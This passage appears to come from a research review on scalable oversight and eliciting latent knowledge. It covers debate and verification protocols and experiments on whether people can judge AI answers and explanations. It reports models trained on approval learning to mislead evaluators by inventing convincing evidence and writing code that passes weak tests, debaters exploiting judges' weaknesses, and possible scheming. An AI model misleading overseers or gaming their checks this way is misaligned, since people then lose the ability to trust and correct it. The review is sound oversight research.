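Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers. At each level of the debate, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from one false claim to another, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With five levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 repetitions would catch Alice 99% of the time, while the full investigation would take about 9.5 billion questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially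 better on the same argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions.

In these proofs, the correct answer to a final question is whatever the human oracle says. Insensitive arguments do offer some protection against human error, because if people wrongly accept 16 of the 66 papers, the other 50 are still a majority. They offer much less if one mistaken belief leads people to accept all 66.

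Chen and colleagues use a single AI instead of two debaters. The AI commits to a list of every question in the investigation, along with the answers it claims people would give, and proves that its conclusion follows from them. Chen and colleagues consider investigations whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. If the AI's conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false, so a person can test the conclusion by rechecking 2/ε answers at random. When ε is 1% and the conclusion is false, rechecking 200 answers finds a false one at least 86% of the time.

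Here ε is a share of the questions the investigation asks, not of ordinary questions. But if people would get a question wrong, rechecking it only confirms the mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that investigations should be robust partly because human judgement is error-prone. In the simplest case, where the questions are fixed in advance, a tolerance of 1% could cover human errors on 0.6% of the questions and false reports by the AI on another 0.4%. Allowing only 0.4% for false reports would raise the number of answers a person has to recheck from 200 to 500. No such split could cover a 40% error rate. The researchers suggest adding robustness by rephrasing questions or taking a majority of several people's answers, which helps only if their mistakes are not shared. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

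Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this kind of check more efficient with a device similar to Cliff. The checker restores the AI to a saved state before each question, so its answer cannot depend on the other questions. The method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the restoration doesn't reach. In a test, the checker typically consulted the oracle about 76 times for computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. But the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the test provides no evidence about human error.

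Other work allows for people who make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying these guarantees has to supply both rates, so Dai's question about where they would come from arises again.

Chen and colleagues also require a description of the investigation, even if the investigation would take too long to carry out. Their open problems include tasks that nobody knows how to do. Translating from an unfamiliar world model is still one of these tasks, because nobody has specified how people would recognise the right correspondence.

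### Leaving the verdict to later selves

Christiano and colleagues considered another way to use a verdict that nobody can yet specify, by letting people gradually become better judges. A person looks at the versions of herself that might exist in 24 hours, depending on what the AI does, and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. If locking the door means she gets dinner and leaving it open means she doesn't, she will probably prefer the self who ate. That self picks another, and so on for many steps. The AI then chooses its action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it. At any step, the person can instead delegate to someone she thinks is wiser, or to a machine.

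The AI has to predict these choices because it must act before anyone makes them. Christiano and colleagues didn't expect it to predict the opinions of distant people in detail. It would mainly need to keep people safe and gain resources and influence for them to use once they had worked out what they wanted.

The proposal was meant to show how useful honest answers to narrow questions could be, and it assumes that ELK has already been solved. The person relies on the AI to tell her whether a future self is really as healthy and free as that self looks on camera. So although the proposal approximates good reflection, it cannot be used to train a reporter to translate what the AI knows.

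It also assumes that the people in the chain are basically reasonable and that keeping them safe is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues admitted that small errors at each step could leave the chain badly wrong, but thought this risk was unavoidable because ordinary life carries it too. If each day carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed error, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 84%. Later selves could correct some of these errors, but not one that left them unable to see that anything was wrong.

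Subtle manipulation could cause such a mistake. The viewer of the ten-second paperclip advertisement never notices anything wrong, so asking her later self would not help. The proposed safeguard averages her ratings across futures that look equally good to her beforehand. Suppose she has no preference among 1,000 advertisements. One would lead her to rate a world devoted to paperclips at 95 out of 100, and each of the others at 2. The average is about 2.1, so the AI gains almost nothing by showing her the one that works.

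Nobody has to detect or understand the manipulation. The method relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it, and it would fail if most possible futures contained the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who breathe slightly altered air and very slowly lose their reason. If most possible mixtures have this effect, the average verdict is that of people who have lost their reason, and normal air looks like the suspicious exception. They suggest giving more weight to the conditions closest to those in which people have historically lived, but the AI would then have to judge which differences matter.

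An outside manipulator chooses from many possible advertisements, so the AI has to estimate what would have happened if the manipulator had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues thought questions like this might remain open even after someone solved ELK. An AI might also make people easily satisfied instead of doing what they want. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues proposed having people outside a possible future evaluate it, though the evaluators might have different preferences from the people living in it. Their best guess for dealing with subtle manipulation was averaging over futures, but they said it would take much more work to find out whether this was viable.

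### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Developers may need fallible people to judge difficult research well before anyone attempts a long chain of delegation. One leading plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do much of the research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if the agents did not try to sabotage the work. Such an assessment estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). People make systematic errors in some of the tasks this requires, such as judging what an honesty test shows about how an AI will behave in other situations.

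Training an agent on reviewers' approval can make the reviewers' mistakes harder to find. Suppose the agent's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can easily see 80 and usually miss 20. If training removes 95% of the visible errors but only 10% of the others, 4 visible errors and 18 hidden ones remain. The research is much better, but 82% of its remaining errors are the kind reviewers usually miss, up from 20%. Reviewers who find little wrong with it may conclude that it is almost free of errors.

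Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. Agents may use concepts that reviewers don't have, and they can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Science has often recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it, as when physicists gave up the aether, the substance once thought to carry light. Here the correction may come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

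The assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. For illustration, suppose the AI initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. Ten reassuring results from independent studies would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the AI is scheming. The same ten results would then reduce the probability of scheming only to about 9%.

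Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to spot because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. The papers are also connected because the agents share training data and the reviewers share biases. Reading only the most important papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice.

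Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current debate protocols can handle these problems. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions helps if those questions are easier, but some will still need judgement, and experts may disagree on them. Debate usually combines the answers by deduction, whereas an assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

Li and colleagues' example has the same problem. An argument based on 66 of 99 papers appears to survive 16 mistakes, but one false assumption could undermine all 66. Alice could list the assumption as a separate claim that everything else depends on. This would raise ρ only from about 4 to about 5, and if the assumption were false, Bob would have about a 20% chance of picking it. But Alice can list only the assumptions she has noticed, and a person would still have to judge each one correctly.

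To find out which protocols help, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or on completed research whose results the AI has not seen. The experimenters would know the right answers in both cases and could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

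## Experiments on whether people can tell faithful explanations from plausible ones

In many experiments, people read an AI's explanation and decide whether to endorse it. Testing whether endorsement tracks faithfulness requires comparing how often people endorse faithful explanations with how often they endorse unfaithful ones, because people might endorse both at the same high rate.

Suppose people endorse 90% of faithful explanations and 85% of unfaithful ones. If they read 100 of each, they endorse 90 faithful explanations and 85 unfaithful ones, so about 51% of the explanations they endorse are faithful, which is little better than a coin toss. If only one explanation in ten is faithful, then out of 1,000 they endorse 90 of the 100 faithful ones and 765 of the 900 unfaithful ones, so only about 11% of the explanations they endorse are faithful.

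When these readers endorse an explanation, the odds that it is faithful rise by a factor of 90/85, or about 1.06. If they endorsed only 30% of unfaithful explanations, the factor would be 3. They would then clearly be tracking faithfulness, but if only one explanation in ten were faithful, three quarters of those they endorsed would still be unfaithful.

The share of faithful explanations varies widely between models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a follow-up from the user suggesting an answer. When a cue had influenced the model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning described that influence. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Among explanations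 endorsed by the readers in the example, those shares would rise to about 60% and 7.4%. Both models are old, and the test covers one aspect of faithfulness, so the numbers illustrate the range more than they describe current systems.

The small gap also matters for training. If developers reward a reporter whenever people endorse its answer, a faithful reporter gets an average reward of 0.90 and an unfaithful one gets 0.85. The unfaithful reporter would need to become only slightly more persuasive to get the higher reward.

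### Right and wrong answers

Most researchers have varied whether the AI's answer is correct, which is easier to establish than whether an explanation is faithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

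The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following texts, which were R1's reasoning trace (the text it produced before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, and a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
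|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgement. But in their data, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two was as wide as with the two-sided explanation. The explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of both, though much more for right answers. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements, so differences of several points could easily be chance.

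Even under the best conditions, people have only weak evidence of whether an answer is right. Half the answers in the experiment were right, and those that people accepted after reading a trace were right 58% of the time. If only one answer in ten had been right, acceptance by the same readers would have raised the probability that an answer was right from 10% to about 13%.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a less favourable pattern. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers independently varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than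 explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much an AI's explanations change people's beliefs. Their 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

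The same experiment found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This gap could arise even if falsehood is no more convincing, because when people start out even slightly right, their ratings have more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by at most one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers had also filtered the explanations for quality, and they had not planned this comparison in advance.

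In Fan, Zhang and Yuan's *When AI Persuades* (2026), 205 people reported nearly identical trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers and in benign explanations of right ones. Most based their trust on the explanation itself, and few on what they knew about the subject. They were easiest to mislead on hard tasks.

These experiments bear on AI translation in one important case, where a false answer is also unfaithful to what the AI represents. If the SmartVault's predictor correctly represents the diamond as stolen, an owner who believes "the diamond is still there" has accepted a mistranslation as well as a falsehood. But none of these studies showed that the AI represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. R1 may have accurately reported its failed attempts at the exam problems. Danry and colleagues produced both honest and deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 complete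 a sentence that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The prompt supplied the verdict in both cases, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the honest explanations were more faithful to the model.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, and they explicitly make no assumption about whether the model used those reasons. Their result therefore concerns people's ability to reject false answers, which a reader could do well without knowing how the AI reached those answers.

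### Sound and flawed reasoning

Some researchers have held the answer fixed and put mistakes into the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), 800 people each looked at a picture and description of an everyday situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone had acted wrongly, and its verdict. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. For some participants, the researchers removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail not in the picture. They also varied whether the verdict agreed with most people's judgement, which they used as the reference answer but did not treat as the moral truth.

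The participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The percentages who said yes were:

| Reasoning | Verdict agrees with the majority | Verdict goes against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Participants reported errors much more often when the reasoning contained them, so people do track whether reasoning is sound. But their reports also depended heavily on how popular the verdict was. When the verdict was unpopular, 27% reported an error in reasoning that had no inserted flaw, and when it was popular, 69% failed to notice a missing step. Agreement with the verdict correlated at 0.82 with trust in the system, which suggests that many participants judged the reasoning by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

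Missing steps are a doubtful test of gullibility because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, a reader may think the missing step too obvious to state. But the test is realistic. Among the six commercial and open models the researchers examined, the commercial ones tended to omit steps, the flaw that people found hardest to notice. Rewriting the reasoning in a confident tone, without changing its content, cut the share of people who reported errors from 38% to 31% for popular verdicts and from 62% to 52% for unpopular ones.

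*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures close to those in the worked example. The 68 participants accepted the AI's answer to a factual question 94% of the time when its reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained a mistake. On average, they rated their trust in the information at 4.09 out of 5 with correct reasoning and 3.81 with flawed reasoning. A single sentence about confidence affected acceptance more than the mistake did. Acceptance was 96% when the AI said it was certain of its reasoning and 84% when it said it was unsure.

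However, people can accept an answer without endorsing the reasoning behind it. One flawed rationale included the false claim that Miami is in California but ended with the correct conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast. A reader who noticed the error still had good reason to accept the conclusion. Some participants said mismatches like this made them wary, and several described checking the steps one by one.

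An explanation's reasoning can also be sound without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might reach the right verdict through a confusion and then write a tidy, sound argument for it. An explanation that described the confusion would be faithful but look worse, so readers who reward sound reasoning will prefer the tidy argument. These experiments show whether people notice when stated reasons do not support an answer, but not whether people would notice that a translation of an AI's world model described something other than what the AI represents.

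A careful reader can detect contradictions and invented details. Danry and colleagues likewise found that logically invalid explanations had less influence. But an unfaithful explanation may contain no detectable flaw, because faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches a process that the reader can't see.

### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

To vary faithfulness, an experimenter needs some explanations known to be faithful and others known not to be, but nobody can check faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers use several indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), most studies of written reasoning get around the problem by planting a known cue, as Chua and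 Evans did. The paper also suggests drawing cases from experiments that change the prompt and observe the model's behaviour.

A test of whether people can recognize faithful explanations would be circular if its correct answers came from human judgment. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of model reasoning with human labels, instructs annotators to read a question, the model's reasoning and its final answer, and then judge whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. It lists gaps, contradictions and missing steps as signs that the reasoning does not. Readers who matched these labels would be agreeing with annotators who had not seen the internal process either.

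Automatic detectors may not solve this problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared detectors with human labels and found that those based on simple metrics mostly picked up whether the model's answer was correct. The strongest detectors, which use a language model as the judge, became less reliable when the answers were wrong, yet the vault's owner needs help when a false answer comes with persuasive reasoning.

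*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) used explanations that could not be faithful because there was no model to describe. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read an explanation for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers chose at random.

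When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups changed their minds only about 8% of the time. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants knew that the AI was supposed to have only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned a singer's "emotive delivery" or an upbeat tempo. Most of the 23 people who answered a question about plausibility found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

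The experiment shows that readers can miss a clear sign of unfaithfulness, but it can't measure how well they tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones because it included no faithful explanations. Spillner and colleagues planned that comparison for a later study.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI had been told sometimes to explain its suggestion and sometimes to give a deliberately false explanation. When people rated responses one at a time, most said they trusted the assistant, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. But they ranked the false explanations lower when they compared responses with one another.

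This is some evidence that comparison helps people, which is encouraging for proposals like the one by Christiano and colleagues to have a judge compare a reporter's answer with an alternative. But a model told to give a false explanation may produce a strange one, and the participants could have ranked it lower because it was less plausible, without detecting that it was unfaithful. The researchers also assumed that the ordinary explanations reported the model's real reasons, which they identify as an important limitation. A better experiment would match faithful and unfaithful explanations for plausibility and test whether people still preferred the faithful ones.

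Palod and colleagues' exam experiment also tested this, though not by design. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations defending R1's answers, so they were not records of R1's reasoning. Yet participants found 83% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's own traces. The comparison is not clean, because reasoning traces can be long and hard to follow, and may themselves be unfaithful. But it does show that people can feel they understand an AI best when they are reading an account another system wrote.

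Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, checked people's judgments against measurements of a model's behaviour. They took reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems. To find out whether a later sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later one again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They removed randomness from the model's choice of words so that only the deletion could change the later sentence.

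In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning states that each sprint is 60 metres, and participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change that statement. The right answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though the sentence that restates the problem, including the length of the sprints, is a natural choice.

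Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. They chose the sentence that mattered 29% of the time and each of the others about 24% of the time on average. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Even when at least half the participants chose the same sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time. Their agreement therefore reflected a shared way of reading more than any knowledge of the model, much like that of Boghossian's 17,000 people who all mistake the same cow for a horse.

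The test may underestimate how well people understand the model's reasoning. Deleting a remark about working step by step might change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem, so someone could fail to predict the next sentence and still understand that the model multiplied three numbers. Levy and colleagues treat the ability to identify these influences as necessary for reading the text as a faithful explanation, but a reader who only wants to know which facts the answer depended on may need less. Even so, this is the most direct evidence among these studies that people can read all of a model's reasoning and still misunderstand how the model uses it.

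Experiments like these test what matters for AI translation, which is whether people endorse an account because it matches the model. The results so far are discouraging, but the evidence is limited. Spillner and colleagues had no faithful explanations, Sharma and colleagues had to assume theirs were faithful, and Levy and colleagues tested only one narrow relation between sentences.

### Training on approval

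Several of the explanations in these experiments came from models already trained on human approval, but none of the experiments compared a model before and after that training. In theory, the training should make it easier for a model to fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence that this happens with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

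The researchers trained models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Collecting people's approval at every step of training is too expensive, so they used substitutes. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

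Paid evaluators then judged the output from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, which they could run. Training made them approve more output in every case, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was barely more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

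The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, but the programs were harder to read and tended to pass those tests anyway. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. It had lost some of the visible flaws that readers in the other experiments relied on. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often.

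Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model in training was given too little of the story to work out the right answer, so it could only learn to sound right. In the programming task, the setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

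Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the language model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the misleading pattern did not return. This suggests that the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that optimizing for users' feedback has already had this effect in deployed products. But they question how strongly the incentive shows up in ordinary training on annotators' feedback.

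People did accept about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers on the story task, and the dispute is over why. The flawed setup is more relevant to eliciting latent knowledge than to ordinary chatbots, because a reward model that judges an argument without seeing the story is like an owner who judges a report without seeing the vault. But the model giving the answers usually lacked the facts too, while the vault's predictor has them. Neither team tested the case that matters most here, in which the model can see the whole story and the judge cannot.

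### How the participants differed from ideal judges

Nearly all these participants were laypeople or students working quickly. Palod and colleagues expected theirs to finish eight exam problems in about 20 minutes. Levy and colleagues allowed roughly an hour for 50 questions. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer against a passage averaging 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. None of the participants could examine the network, see how it responded to other prompts, or learn its world model.

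The results therefore describe what people actually endorse, and a defender of the idealized standard can fairly say that none of the participants met its conditions. The sceptic needs evidence that better conditions would not help, and the differences between participants give mixed hints. In the exam experiment, people who said they already knew the answer judged the AI's bare answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Fan and colleagues found that people with less formal education were easier to mislead. But Danry and colleagues found that scoring high on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection, and people with more education or more experience of AI did no better at Levy and colleagues' task.

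Knowing the subject lets a reader check an answer without trusting the explanation, which may be why it helped with the exam problems. It helps less in judging what a model represents. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, all the participants could do the arithmetic and the model had solved every problem correctly, but the participants still could not tell which of the model's sentences had influenced the next.

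## Experiments on whether training and assistance improve judges

Sceptics of idealized endorsement expect people to remain unreliable judges of an AI's answers even under better conditions. Researchers have tested some of those conditions by giving people more time, an AI they can question, arguments on both sides, or lessons drawn from the AI. Most of these experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

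### More right answers without better judgement

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that habits such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none.

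People probably talk for longer about harder questions, so the long conversations may not have caused the mistakes. But the transcripts contain no evidence that cross-examination helped with these questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and guesses half of the other 80 correctly, for a score of 60. A model that is right 75% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, scores 75. If she answers her 20 and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 80, although she has not evaluated any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy adds only 0.2 points to the model's score, and it adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question she knows. The vault's owner likewise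 can't improve on the model's answer this way when a fault in the camera's memory hides a theft.

The explanation doesn't account for all the earlier results. Bowman's participants also beat the model on questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. Prior knowledge could hardly have helped them with those questions. The length of the conversation also made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, typically for about seven minutes per question. Accepting the model's original answers every time would have made them right 75% of the time.

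In the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), the model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. Questioning therefore exposed the model's error in those 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192. It would probably expose fewer errors in a model that gave false answers that were consistent with each other.

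Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly greater. They did better when the model was wrong, in line with the benefit of two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### Time to check the answer

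For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The participants first estimated the probability of each possible answer. They then read an answer from an early version of GPT-4, revised their estimates, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

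Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This resembles the use of AI critics. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. GPT-4's questions were weaker help because they suggested where to look without identifying a flaw.

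The extra questions did not improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from the model would again have been right 75% of the time. Experts reviewed the suggestions participants received on the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better critic might have improved accuracy.

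More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, although it moved them less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Several people said they had concluded that GPT-4 was correct because they found nothing to contradict it.

This can be sensible reasoning in a single case. Suppose GPT-4 has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five and never cast doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should raise the probability that GPT-4 is right to about 79%. But when the answer is wrong, one search in five will expose it and reduce that probability to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment it rose. Part of the rise may have come from people who had given GPT-4 too little credit before researching. Recchia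 and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any of GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen its answers. Two of the ten got 43 and 42 questions right, more than GPT-4 or any of the 106, while two others got 28 and 24. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results establish little. But seeing the AI's answer first may bring weak judges up to its level and keep strong ones from rising above it.

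The experiment provides little evidence about expertise. People with professional experience in medicine or law did not do significantly better, but there were few of them. The analysis also combined all four subjects, which could easily have hidden a surgeon's advantage on questions about surgery.

### Debates with human judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. The following year, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

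Two newer experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time.

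Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. The detailed results imply that people ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the right answer and 63% of those where it argued for the wrong one. Their agreement therefore depended partly on whether the adviser was right, but a developer who rewarded the adviser for winning agreement would still have rewarded most of its arguments for wrong answers.

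Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as whether a European laboratory had sustained nuclear fusion. Each of 92 people chose between two statements, read one debate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, as 19 people corrected a mistake and four gave up a right answer. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

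The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only nine points higher than that of people with a single adviser, and a gap that size could be due to chance in groups this small. The evidence for debate is stronger because Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with different subjects and debaters. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a false belief about the general topic improved most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right.

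Combining judges' verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debates to 63% after. Giving more weight to confident judges resulted in 65% accuracy. Discussing the debate with one another made judges more confident but no more accurate.

Among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in that analysis. This difference gives some support to Christiano and colleagues' idea of letting a judge decline doubtful cases, but the confident judges' 25% error rate is far higher than the proposal allows.

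The debaters probably knew more than the judges in both experiments, so the gains did not depend on the judges being the stronger party. But a single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had beaten a leading model that simply gives the answer it prefers. Carro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, while people were right 58% of the time after reading one. The vault's owner cannot solve her problem by deferring to an AI, because she is trying to find out whether to trust its answers.

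Debate could also make judges worse if the gap in ability between debaters and judges were wider. Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. AI judges differ from people in many ways besides ability, so this result only suggests that stronger debaters might make human judges worse.

The debaters in these two experiments had not trained against the people judging them. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If debaters trained against human judges, those judges might lose some of their gains in the same way.

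### Four grandmasters study AlphaZero

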